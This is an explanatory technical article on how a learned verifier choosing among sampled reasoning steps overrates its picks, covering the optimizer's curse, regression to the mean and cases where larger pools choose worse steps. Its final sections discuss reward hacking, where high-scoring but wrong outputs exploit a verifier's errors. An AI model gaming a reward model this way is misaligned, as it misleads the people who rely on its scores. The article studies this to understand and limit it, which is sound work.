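# Selection bias when a learned verifier picks among sampled reasoning steps

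## What happens when a verifier picks the next reasoning step?

A large language model usually solves a mathematics problem in writing, step by step, and a mistake in an early step can make the later steps wrong. One way to lower that risk is to have the model, called the generator, write several candidates for the next step and have a second model, called the verifier, score each candidate so that the highest-scoring one can be chosen. A verifier trained to score intermediate steps as well as final answers is called a process reward model, or PRM. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the verifier happens to overrate it, so the winning score tends to be higher than the step deserves.

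### One round of selection

Each round starts from a prefix, which consists of the problem and the steps accepted so far. The generator samples n candidates for the next step, which differ because sampling is random. The verifier scores each candidate given the prefix, usually between 0 and 1. The candidate with the highest score is added to the prefix for the next round, and the other n − 1 are discarded. This continues until a step contains the final answer. The procedure is step-level best-of-n, which many papers call greedy search.

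Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested step selection with eight candidates per step, generated by a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On average over seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, a single unguided solution was right 57.4% of the time, and a majority vote over eight solutions was right 62.5% of the time. Step selection reached 63.5% with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) and 66.6% with a 72-billion-parameter one. They warn that the top-scoring step may not be correct, and suggest search methods that can backtrack.

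Whole-solution best-of-n and beam search also combine a generator with a verifier. In whole-solution best-of-n, as Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) define it in *Know What You Don't Know*, the generator writes n complete solutions and the verifier's scores determine which one is selected. For a ten-step solution with n = 8, this generates about eighty steps, as step-level selection does, but makes one choice instead of ten. Beam search keeps K prefixes at a time. The generator extends each prefix with M candidate steps, the verifier scores all K × M results, and the best K go on to the next round. With K = 1, this is step-level best-of-n, as *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) points out. With a larger K, a good step that ranks second is also kept.

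*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same verifiers under both kinds of best-of-8, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator. The figures below are average accuracies in percent over six mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, a single unguided solution scored 41.0 and a majority vote over eight scored 48.0.

| Verifier | Whole-solution best-of-8 | Step-level best-of-8 |
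|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 43.1 | 40.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 47.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| GPRM-4B | 50.1 | 55.0 |

Six of the seven verifiers do worse when they choose at every step than when they choose among whole solutions, and ReasonEval-7B does slightly worse than no selection. The exception is GPRM-4B, which scores each candidate step after the generator has extended it into a full solution. This raises the token count by 71.7%. Without the extra text, the same verifier reaches 48.6. The pattern is consistent with scoring errors doing more harm when selection happens more often, but it does not establish this, because the two methods also differ in other ways. A verifier that scores whole solutions can use the final answer, and a search that keeps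 one prefix loses the variety of eight independent attempts.

### Where step-level verifiers are in use

Many current models reason at length without a separate verifier. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check, which *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes as a standard paradigm. In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) call these models implicit because the reasoning structure is in the weights, and contrast them with explicit ones that run a search outside the model.

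Step-level verifiers are still useful in both beam search and reinforcement learning. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that training on final answers alone gives each solution only a single score, and that methods comparing solutions within a group have nothing to learn from when every sampled solution to a hard problem is wrong. Scoring individual steps can provide a training signal in such cases. Their process reward model improves on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used verifier from Alibaba, by 5.6% on average in beam search and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

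Step-level scoring has also spread to more kinds of tasks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports step-level rewards in multimodal reasoning and in agents that act over many turns. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) attach verifier scores to the individual steps of such agents during training. In software testing, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a PRM to guide a beam search with K = 3, which keeps the three highest-scoring paths after each step. The analysis of best-of-n applies directly only when a system ranks sampled candidates and acts on the ranking, not when a score serves only as a training reward.

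### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns from labeled reasoning steps, and the labels come from people, sampled completions or other models.

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on steps that a model wrote for competition-style problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. In the second phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the data from that phase have no labels for steps after a solution's first error.

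*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces human annotators with rollouts, which are completions of the solution sampled from a given prefix. A step gets a good label if completions that start after it reach the known correct answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the same method with eight rollouts per step and tried two kinds of label: a soft label, which is the share of the eight that end correctly, and a hard label, which counts the step as correct if at least one does. The hard label with this lenient threshold worked best in their tests, but the resulting score can overstate the chance of success. A step from which the generator succeeds only 20% of the time gets a positive label with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

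The remaining source of step labels is a model judge. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a 72-billion-parameter language model the problem and the solution and told it to check each paragraph in order, stopping at the first error. They then trained one PRM on each kind of label and tested all of them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the first wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 with 264,000 samples. The one trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on rollouts 40.1, each with the same 860,000 samples. On whole-solution best-of-8 the order reversed, though the scores were close, with 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for the judge and 65.9% for rollouts. The team's explanation is that generators often reach a right answer through flawed steps, and best-of-n rewards a verifier that lets such solutions pass. The comparison between rollouts and the judge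 is more reliable because the human labels belong to different solutions.

All of these kinds of labels contain some errors. A manual check of 450 rollout-based labels from the test-generation system above led to 46 corrections. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a PRM for systems that search documents before they answer, human reviewers agreed with the judge's labels 84% of the time on a sample of 50 trajectories. A second audit, by a stronger model, found agreement far above chance on steps that give an answer (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but only slightly above chance on intermediate reasoning steps (κ = 0.12). Intermediate steps made up only a tenth of that audit, so the low figure rests on few cases.

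### A valid step and a promising step

A verifier's score for a step may estimate either the step's validity, meaning whether it is correct given what came before it, or its success probability, meaning the chance that the generator reaches a correct final answer from there. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores validity as the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. Multiplying these scores along the path gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. Park and colleagues use success probability, which they estimate by counting correct rollouts.

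A step's validity can differ greatly from its success probability. Take the sum 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(99·100). One candidate step rewrites each term 1/(k(k+1)) as 1/k − 1/(k+1), after which nearly everything cancels and the next line gives the answer, 99/100. Another candidate step is to rewrite all 99 fractions over the common denominator 99!·100!. This step is valid, but the generator must then add 99 integers of more than 300 digits each, and it will almost certainly make a mistake unless it drops the plan. The second step therefore has a validity close to 1 and a success probability close to 0.

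Conversely, a generator can make a mistake and repair it in a later step, so Gan and colleagues model a "repair" probability for each step alongside the probability that the step breaks a sound argument. Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe steps that look flawed in isolation but prove to be turning points. Their verifier put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when it could not use the later steps, and in 15.7% when it could.

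Labelling rules do not always separate a step's correctness from its chance of leading to a correct solution. The PRM800K rules would probably make the common-denominator step neutral, since it is correct but makes no progress. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng and colleagues (2025) count a step as good even if its direction proves wrong, provided the approach was logical. *AutoPRM* (2024) combines both targets in one label, using an older definition from Uesato and colleagues in which a step is a significant error if it is incorrect or if the correct solution cannot be reached without revising it. Rollout labels lean towards success probability, and there is some evidence that the scores of PRMs trained on them do too. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues combined step scores into a score for a whole solution, PRMs trained on rollouts did best with the last step's score alone, which already reflects the whole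 path, while PRMs trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum of all step scores.

The probability of success also depends on which model continues the solution. A strong generator may easily finish from a step where a small one fails, but a PRM usually has no input identifying the generator, as Park and colleagues note.

The gap between a step's validity and its probability of success is separate from selection bias, because it can exist even when there is only one candidate. A perfect judge of validity would score the common-denominator step near 1, even though its probability of success is near 0. If the gap varies between candidates, it can affect which one is selected, as any other error can. To measure selection bias, we must therefore first decide what the score should estimate. From here on, "true quality" means probability of success unless stated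 otherwise.

### Overstatement, baseline bias and selection bias

Suppose the generator has written four candidates for the next step, and we have run enough rollouts to know the true quality of each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | True quality | Verifier's score | Score minus true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.82 | +0.27 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
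| D | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.07 |

Step-level best-of-4 keeps B, although A is the better step. B's score exceeds its true quality by 0.27. The overstatement is the average difference between the kept step's score and its true quality over many rounds.

Part of it has nothing to do with the contest. This verifier is a little generous across the board, and a candidate drawn at random from the four would come with a score 0.07 too high on average. The same average over many rounds is the baseline bias. What remains, 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20, comes from choosing the highest score, and its average is the selection bias:

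overstatement = baseline bias + selection bias.

Averaged over many rounds, the selection part is normally positive, and its size depends on the number of candidates and on how much of the variation in scores is error. In a single round it can be negative, because the verifier may underrate the winning step.

Subtracting 0.07 from all four scores removes the verifier's baseline bias but not the selection bias. B still scores highest, at 0.75, which is 0.20 above its true quality. An inflated score also doesn't prove that the choice did harm. B is worse than A by 0.15, but it is better than a random pick, which would have a true quality of 0.50 on average.

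If a system uses scores only to rank candidates, the size of the winning score doesn't matter, because any rescaling that preserves the order leads to the same choice. The size matters when the system also uses the score to decide when to backtrack, when to give up, or what budget to set. Park and colleagues use the score p to compute how many completions to sample for a chance C that at least one is correct, which is log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up. For C = 0.9 and B's score of 0.82, the formula gives two completions. With B's true quality of 0.55 it gives three, and sampling only two leaves about an 80% chance that at least one is correct.

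## Why does the winning step score higher than it deserves?

In the four-candidate example, step B won because the verifier overrated it by 0.27. Winners are often overrated even when the verifier has no baseline bias, meaning that its error (score minus true quality) averages zero for every candidate. The winner has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the best step, the one with the highest true quality. Its true quality is no higher than the best step's, so the verifier's error on the winner is at least as large as its error on the best step. The error on the best step averages zero because the verifier's errors don't affect which step is truly best. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

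Ben-Haim (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and the errors can depend on one another. The proof gives only the direction of the bias, and to find its size we need to know how much quality and error vary between candidates.

### A simple model of the scores

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. Among candidates from one prefix, true quality is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the quality spread. Each error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the verifier noise, and is independent of the candidate's quality and of the other errors.

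The running example in this section uses μ = 0.50 and τ = σ = 0.10, so about two thirds of the candidates have a true quality between 0.40 and 0.60. The verifier's score is within 0.10 of that quality about two thirds of the time.

An error that is the same for every candidate sampled from a prefix doesn't change which candidate wins. It is part of the baseline bias, which is added to everything calculated below. The noise σ includes only errors that differ between candidates.

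The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). In the example this is 0.141, larger than the spread of true quality.

### How far ahead is the highest of n scores?

The winning score is the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution. On average, it is κ(n) standard deviations above that distribution's mean, where κ(n) is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

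With two draws, κ can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal draws, the average has mean zero and half the distance has mean 1/√π, so κ(2) is about 0.56. For more draws, a computer can find the mean from the distribution of the maximum. The maximum lies below a value v only if all n draws do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that one draw lies below v.

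A common shortcut is to replace κ(n) with √(2 ln n), which is much too large for the values of n in use here:

| n | κ(n) | √(2 ln n) | Error of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | +109% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | +62% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 | +43% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | +33% |

The shortcut is an upper bound for every n, and its relative error goes to zero very slowly as n grows. At n = 1,000, the shortcut is still about 15% too high. Hu and Tang (2026), who study a similar selection problem in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, also warn that the approximation holds only for large numbers of candidates. Using it for best-of-4 would overestimate the selection bias by more than 50%.

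Each doubling of n adds a little less to κ than the one before. Going from two candidates to four takes two extra samples and adds 0.47, while going from eight to sixteen takes eight extra samples and adds 0.34.

### How much of the lead is real?

On average, the winner's score exceeds the mean by √(τ² + σ²)·κ(n). With 16 candidates in the running example, the excess is 0.141 × 1.77, or about 0.25, so the winner scores about 0.75.

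Part of this lead is quality and part is luck. A step with a score far above the mean probably has above-average quality, but it probably also has a positive error. Its true quality is therefore likely to be closer to the mean than its score is, an effect called regression to the mean. In the normal model, a step with score s has an expected true quality of

μ + r·(s − μ), where r = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

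The factor r is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. In the example it is 0.5, so a step that scores 0.10 above the mean is on average only 0.05 better than the mean. The same factor applies to the winner because the candidates are independent, so once we know a step's own score, we learn nothing more about its quality from the other candidates' scores.

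Multiplying the winner's lead by r gives the part that is real, and the rest is selection bias:

- winner's score = μ + √(τ² + σ²)·κ(n)
- winner's true quality = μ + τ²/√(τ² + σ²)·κ(n)
- selection bias = σ²/√(τ² + σ²)·κ(n)

Animal breeders have long used the second formula, known as the breeder's equation, to predict how much of selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. Hu and Tang derive the same results for language models, with an extra term for the error that all candidates share.

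For the running example, the formulas give these averages:

| n | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Selection bias | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.540 | 0.040 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.073 | 0.603 |
| 8 | 0.701 | 0.601 | 0.101 | 0.642 |
| 16 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.677 |

Going from 2 candidates to 16 triples the selection bias, but it also raises the winner's true quality from 0.540 to 0.625. In this model, both rise in proportion to κ(n), so a growing gap between score and quality is not by itself a reason to sample fewer candidates. The last column shows the quality a perfect verifier would achieve. For every n, the noisy verifier achieves about 71% of the perfect verifier's gain over a random pick, because the fraction is √r.

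A high winning score is also poor evidence of a good verifier. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.20, with everything else unchanged, raises the average winning score at n = 16 from 0.75 to 0.89 but lowers the winner's true quality from 0.625 to 0.58. Someone who compared these two verifiers by their winning scores would choose the worse one.

The result that more candidates help doesn't depend on normal distributions. In *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem*, Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem, where someone picks from a pool of candidates after seeing a noisy rating of each. They assume that a higher rating always makes high quality more likely. Under this assumption, picking the top-rated candidate is the best strategy, and a larger pool never lowers the chance that the pick belongs to, say, the best 10% of the population. As the pool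 grows, this chance approaches 1 with normal distributions but levels off below 1 with some others. If the assumption fails, a larger pool can make the choice worse.

### A test of the formula on language models

Hu and Tang tested the formula on systems that improve their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model writes four new versions of its own instruction, and the system scores each version on a small set of questions. The highest-scoring version replaces the current one if it scores higher. Choosing an instruction this way poses the same statistical problem as choosing a reasoning step.

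To test this, the researchers split 600 held-out questions into two parts. They picked the best of the four versions on one part, which had between 8 and 256 questions, and used the other to find its real lead over the average version. Under the formula, the real lead divided by the lead measured during selection should equal the reliability. Across nine settings, the normal model's prediction of this ratio was off by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of effects, which had a long tail of very bad rewrites. With 16 questions for selection, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real.

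These results support the model's arithmetic more than its assumptions about verifiers. The errors in this test came from choosing questions at random, which does not systematically favor any kind of instruction. A learned verifier can consistently overrate certain kinds of steps, and its errors may then depend on which kinds the generator tends to produce.

Hu and Tang also show that a threshold can create selection bias with only one candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, and the system accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. The measurement is unbiased, but when the change is accepted, it overstates the effect by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. A search that accepts a step only above a minimum score has the same problem.

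### Perfect verifiers and identical candidates

If the verifier makes no errors that differ between candidates (σ = 0), the winner is always the best step and there is no selection bias. The winner's score and true quality both exceed the mean by τ·κ(n).

At the other extreme, all candidates are equally good (τ = 0), and the winner's lead is entirely due to error. The selection bias is σ·κ(n), the largest this model allows for a given σ and n. With σ = 0.10 and n = 16, it is about 0.18. The choice does no harm, however, because any other candidate would have been just as good. Candidates that are rewordings of the same step come close to this case.

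*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the identical-candidates case in decision analysis and gives the selection bias its name. In it, a person estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. When three options are equally good, that estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, which is κ(3). With ten options, the average is 1.54, which is κ(10).

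They then gave three options different true values, separated by equal steps. The disappointment figures in the original article were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce them. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the right values in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

| Distance between neighbouring true values, in units of σ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment, in units of σ |
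|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

When the options are one standard deviation apart, the person chooses correctly almost three quarters of the time but is still disappointed by more than half a standard deviation on average. The original article put this average disappointment at 0.22. Choosing correctly doesn't remove the bias, because the best option is more likely to win when its estimate is too high.

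### Scores that cannot exceed 1

Verifier scores usually lie between 0 and 1, while a normal distribution has no limits. This makes little difference in the running example, because the best of 16 scores averages only 0.75. But if the prefix were easier and the mean quality were 0.80, with the same spread and noise, the formula would give an average winning score of 1.05, which is impossible.

Suppose scores are capped at 1, so that any score that would have been higher becomes exactly 1. This happens to about 8% of the candidates. With 16 candidates, there is a 73% chance that at least one scores 1, and if several do, the choice between them is arbitrary. The average true quality of the candidates at the cap is about 0.93. (This is slightly too high, because the normal model also puts a few true qualities above 1.) With a very large number of candidates, the winner almost always scores 1,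 so its average true quality levels off at about 0.93 and the overstatement at about 0.07. The cap therefore limits the selection bias, but it also removes the benefit of further sampling.

Many verifiers have no hard cap but compress high values so that they approach 1 without reaching it. This preserves the order of the candidates, so the same step wins and its true quality is unchanged. Chin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their problem, that any rescaling which preserves the order leaves the chance of a good pick unchanged. But the scores of good steps bunch together near 1, where rounding can turn small differences into ties.

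Errors also become lopsided near the top of the scale. A verifier can overrate a step with a true quality of 0.95 by at most 0.05, but it can underrate the same step by much more. Error then depends on quality, so the formula for regression to the mean becomes inaccurate.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε. If all n options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.60ε for four options and 0.88ε for sixteen. When the options differ in quality, the winner's score overstates its own quality by at most this much on average, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the n errors. The bias never reaches ε, whereas κ(n) has no upper limit. If the options differ so much that their error ranges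 don't overlap, the best one always wins and the bias is zero.

### The optimizer's curse and related ideas

The idea behind the optimizer's curse is older than the name. Smith and Winkler credit Harrison and March (1984) with the term "postdecision surprise", which is what a decision turns out to be worth minus what the decision maker expected. If each estimate is right on average, the average surprise is zero for a randomly chosen option but negative for the option with the highest estimate.

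Thrun and Schwartz found the same effect in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a system learns the value of each possible action in each situation. To update an action's value, the system uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next situation. If a neural network supplies these estimates with errors that average zero, the highest one is still too high on average, and the update passes the inflated value back to the earlier situation. Thrun and Schwartz tested several kinds of network on a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more. Step-level best-of-n doesn't have this feedback loop unless the winning scores also serve as training targets.

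The better-known "winner's curse" originally referred to auctions. Several bidders estimate the value of the same item, and the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. In the optimizer's curse, one decision maker estimates the values of several options, which is closer to what a verifier does. Many researchers now use the older name, "winner's curse", for both. For example, in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) discuss policies for matching refugees to places. A common way to evaluate such a policy is to estimate its benefits with a model fitted to past data, and they warn that the winner's curse makes these estimates too optimistic.

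### Why a correct posterior mean avoids the bias

Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value instead of as the value itself. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any estimates come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates into a posterior distribution, and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the assumed distribution of errors are correct, the chosen option is on average worth its posterior mean.

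This works because a candidate's posterior mean is its average true quality given all the scores. In all rounds where the verifier gives the same set of scores, the same candidate has the highest posterior mean and wins. Its average true quality over those rounds equals its posterior mean. This holds for every set of scores, so it also holds on average over all rounds. Choosing the highest posterior mean adds no bias because the posterior mean already accounts for all the scores on which the choice depends.

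An ordinary unbiased score lacks this property. In the running example, the verifier is unbiased, so steps with a true quality of 0.60 have an average score of 0.60. But steps with a score of 0.60 have an average true quality of only 0.55. The second average matters here because the verifier picks steps by their scores.

The posterior mean in the normal model is the formula for regression to the mean, μ + r·(s − μ). For the average winner among 16 candidates, it lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.625, the winner's true quality. The formula moves every score towards the mean by the same proportion, so the order of the candidates doesn't change and the same one wins. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) show in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* that the order also stays the same for other distributions of true quality, as long as the noise is normal and equally large for all candidates.

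If the noise differs between candidates, using the posterior mean can change which step is chosen as well as its estimated quality. Suppose one step scores 0.80 but is of a kind the verifier judges poorly (σ = 0.20), and another scores 0.70 with σ = 0.05. With the same prior as before, their posterior means are 0.56 and 0.66, so the step with the lower score is the better choice.

The guarantee holds only if the prior matches the distribution of the true values. If we assume a mean quality of 0.60 in the running example when it is really 0.50, the average winner's corrected score is 0.675, which is 0.05 too high. If we get the mean right but assume a quality spread of 0.20 instead of the true 0.10, the corrected score is 0.70, and more than half of the original bias remains. Ben-Haim raises the same practical problem when he asks where the necessary distributions would come from. Finding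 the right distribution is especially difficult for a step verifier, because both the average quality of the candidates and their spread can change from one prefix to the next.

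## When is the chosen step worse, and not only overrated?

In the normal model, sampling more candidates increases the overstatement but also improves the chosen step. Outside that model, the step chosen from a large pool can be worse on average than one chosen from a smaller pool, and even worse than a candidate picked at random.

### The condition for harm

The expected quality at a score s is the average true quality of all the steps that could follow a prefix and that the verifier would score s. Adding candidates never lowers the highest score in the pool, so it can lower the chosen step's average quality only if, over some range of scores, expected quality falls as the score rises.

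In a large pool, the choice depends mostly on how well the verifier judges the steps it scores highest. The winner among n candidates comes from the top 5% of scores with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 56% for 16 candidates and 96% for 64. A verifier can therefore make bad choices even if it judges the other 95% of steps perfectly.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the pool size at which quality stops rising. Let u be a step's rank, meaning the share of possible steps that score lower, and let q(u) be the expected quality at that rank. The winner's average quality is

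∫₀¹ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du,

and at a turning point its derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which at n = 16 means steps scoring in the top 6%. A slightly larger pool gives more weight to these steps and less to all others, so it does harm if the top-scoring steps are worse than the ones they displace.

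The normal model shows how bad a verifier must be for this to happen throughout the range. Let c be the covariance between true quality and error, which the earlier formulas took to be zero. The expected quality at score s is then

μ + (τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c) · (s − μ).

The denominator is the variance of the scores, which is positive, so expected quality falls as the score rises only if c is below −τ². Under the same condition, better steps get lower scores on average. The covariance c can't be lower than −τσ, so the noise σ must also exceed the quality spread τ. In the running example both are 0.10, so selection can't be harmful, whatever the correlation between quality and error. With σ = 0.20 and a correlation of −0.8, the winner among 16 candidates scores 0.74 on average, but its true quality averages 0.42, compared with 0.50 for a random pick.

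In the normal model, expected quality changes with the score at a constant rate. Selection therefore either helps for every number of candidates n or hurts for every n. If the chosen step first improves with more candidates and then gets worse, the scores must have some other distribution.

### A rare error that outscores correct steps

Suppose 40% of the candidates are correct steps, which the verifier scores 0.80. Another 58% are ordinary errors, which score 0.40, and the last 2% are deceptive errors, which score 0.95. For simplicity, assume the generator always succeeds from a correct step and never from a wrong one.

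A correct step wins if the pool contains at least one correct step and no deceptive error. The chance of no deceptive error among n candidates is 0.98ⁿ. From this we subtract the chance that all n are ordinary errors, 0.58ⁿ, which gives

chance of choosing a correct step = 0.98ⁿ − 0.58ⁿ.

| n | Chance of choosing a correct step | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
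| 6 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

The first few candidates help because they make it likely that the pool contains a correct step. After the peak at six candidates, each extra one mostly adds another chance of a deceptive error. From 46 candidates on, the verifier's choice is worse than a random pick. The winning score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

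The example also shows that overrating a step is different from choosing a worse one. With six candidates, the winner's average score is slightly below its chance of being correct. With 16, the average score is 0.12 above that chance, and the winner is a worse choice than with six, but still far better than a random pick.

This verifier would do well in an ordinary test, preferring a random correct step to a random wrong one 97% of the time. Reducing deceptive errors to 0.2%, with 59.8% ordinary errors, moves the peak only from six candidates to eleven, but it raises the chance of choosing a correct step to 0.97 at the peak and slows the later decline, so that the chance is still 0.88 at n = 64. If deceptive errors scored 0.80, the same as correct steps, the chance would level off at about 0.95 and never fall.

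Khalaf and colleagues state that the winner's quality can have at most one turning point as n grows. This holds here because expected quality changes direction only once as the score increases, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a correct step that scores 0.99. As n grows, the chance of a correct choice then rises to 0.85, falls to about 0.03 near 260 candidates, and climbs towards 1 as these rare steps start to appear in the pool.

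### Heavy-tailed noise

The deceptive errors did harm because they were all wrong steps. Large scoring errors do less harm when they are equally likely to affect correct and wrong steps. Suppose that a glitch gives a random 2% of all steps a score of 0.95, while the remaining correct steps score 0.80 and the remaining wrong steps score 0.40. The chance of choosing a correct step is then 0.89 with six candidates, 0.83 with 16 and 0.56 with 64. It approaches 0.40, the chance for a random pick, because a very large pool almost always contains a step with a glitched score, and that step is chosen.

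*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good step with a favorable error, because an error large enough to produce that score alone is extremely rare. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score more likely comes from one huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. If the errors are independent of quality and their tail is heavy enough relative to the tail of quality, the average quality of steps scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, that average instead grows without bound.

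The chosen step can be worse on average than a random pick only if the verifier's errors depend on the steps' quality in some way. If the errors are independent of quality, better candidates are more likely to win, however heavy the errors' tail. This is because, when one candidate's error and all the other candidates' scores are held fixed, that candidate wins only if its own quality is high enough.

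Verifier scores between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the glitch example shows that a small share of large errors is enough to produce the same pattern.

### Unequal noise

A verifier's errors can depend on quality even if it is right on average at every level of quality, because some kinds of step may be harder to judge than others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality has a standard normal distribution. The verifier scores steps perfectly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, and adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the rest. Nearly all very high scores then belong to mediocre steps with large errors. They give the average quality at extremely high scores as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the noisily scored steps need the smallest errors to reach those scores. Their point still holds, because the average would have no upper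 limit if the noise were equal for all steps.

The scores of wrong steps may vary more than those of correct steps, and sampling more candidates can then make the chosen step worse. Suppose half the candidates are correct and scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for correct steps, and an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for wrong ones. A step that scores 0.75 has an 88% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 34% at 0.85 and 3% at 0.90, because these scores are three and four standard deviations above the average for correct steps, but less than three above the average for wrong ones. The probability that the highest-scoring step is correct rises from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.81 with five, then falls to 0.73 with 16 and 0.49 with 64.

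Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, develop this into a theory of whole-solution best-of-n. The choice is right if the best-scoring correct solution beats the best-scoring wrong one. In small pools, the outcome depends mainly on whether a typical correct solution outscores a typical wrong one. In large pools, it depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. When both sets of scores are normal and correct solutions have the higher average, the standard deviations σ_c (correct) and σ_w (wrong) determine the result:

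- If σ_w is no larger than σ_c, the chance of a correct choice approaches 1.
- If σ_w is larger, the chance first rises and eventually falls to 0.

They estimate the turning point by asking when the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores. In the example above, this gives about 7, close to the true peak at five. The estimate relies on the √(2 ln n) shortcut, so it is only a rough guide for small pools.

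The researchers tested the theory on 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 solutions per pair. They used six reward models, which are verifiers that give each whole solution a single score. In 71% of the cases, correct solutions had the higher average score and wrong solutions had the larger variance. This pattern eventually leads to harm if scores are normally distributed.

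The turning point can still be far beyond any practical pool size. For solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, n* estimated from the average figures is about 125 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and about 25,000 on the harder MATH benchmark. Over all problems, this reward model's accuracy kept rising, from 33.5% with 32 solutions to 39.5% with 8,192. In a subset of cases where Yano and colleagues report reward hacking, it stayed near 16% up to 512 solutions, then fell to 4.9% at 8,192. A draw of that size includes most of the 10,000 solutions, so the result for each problem depends largely on whether a few top-scoring solutions are correct.

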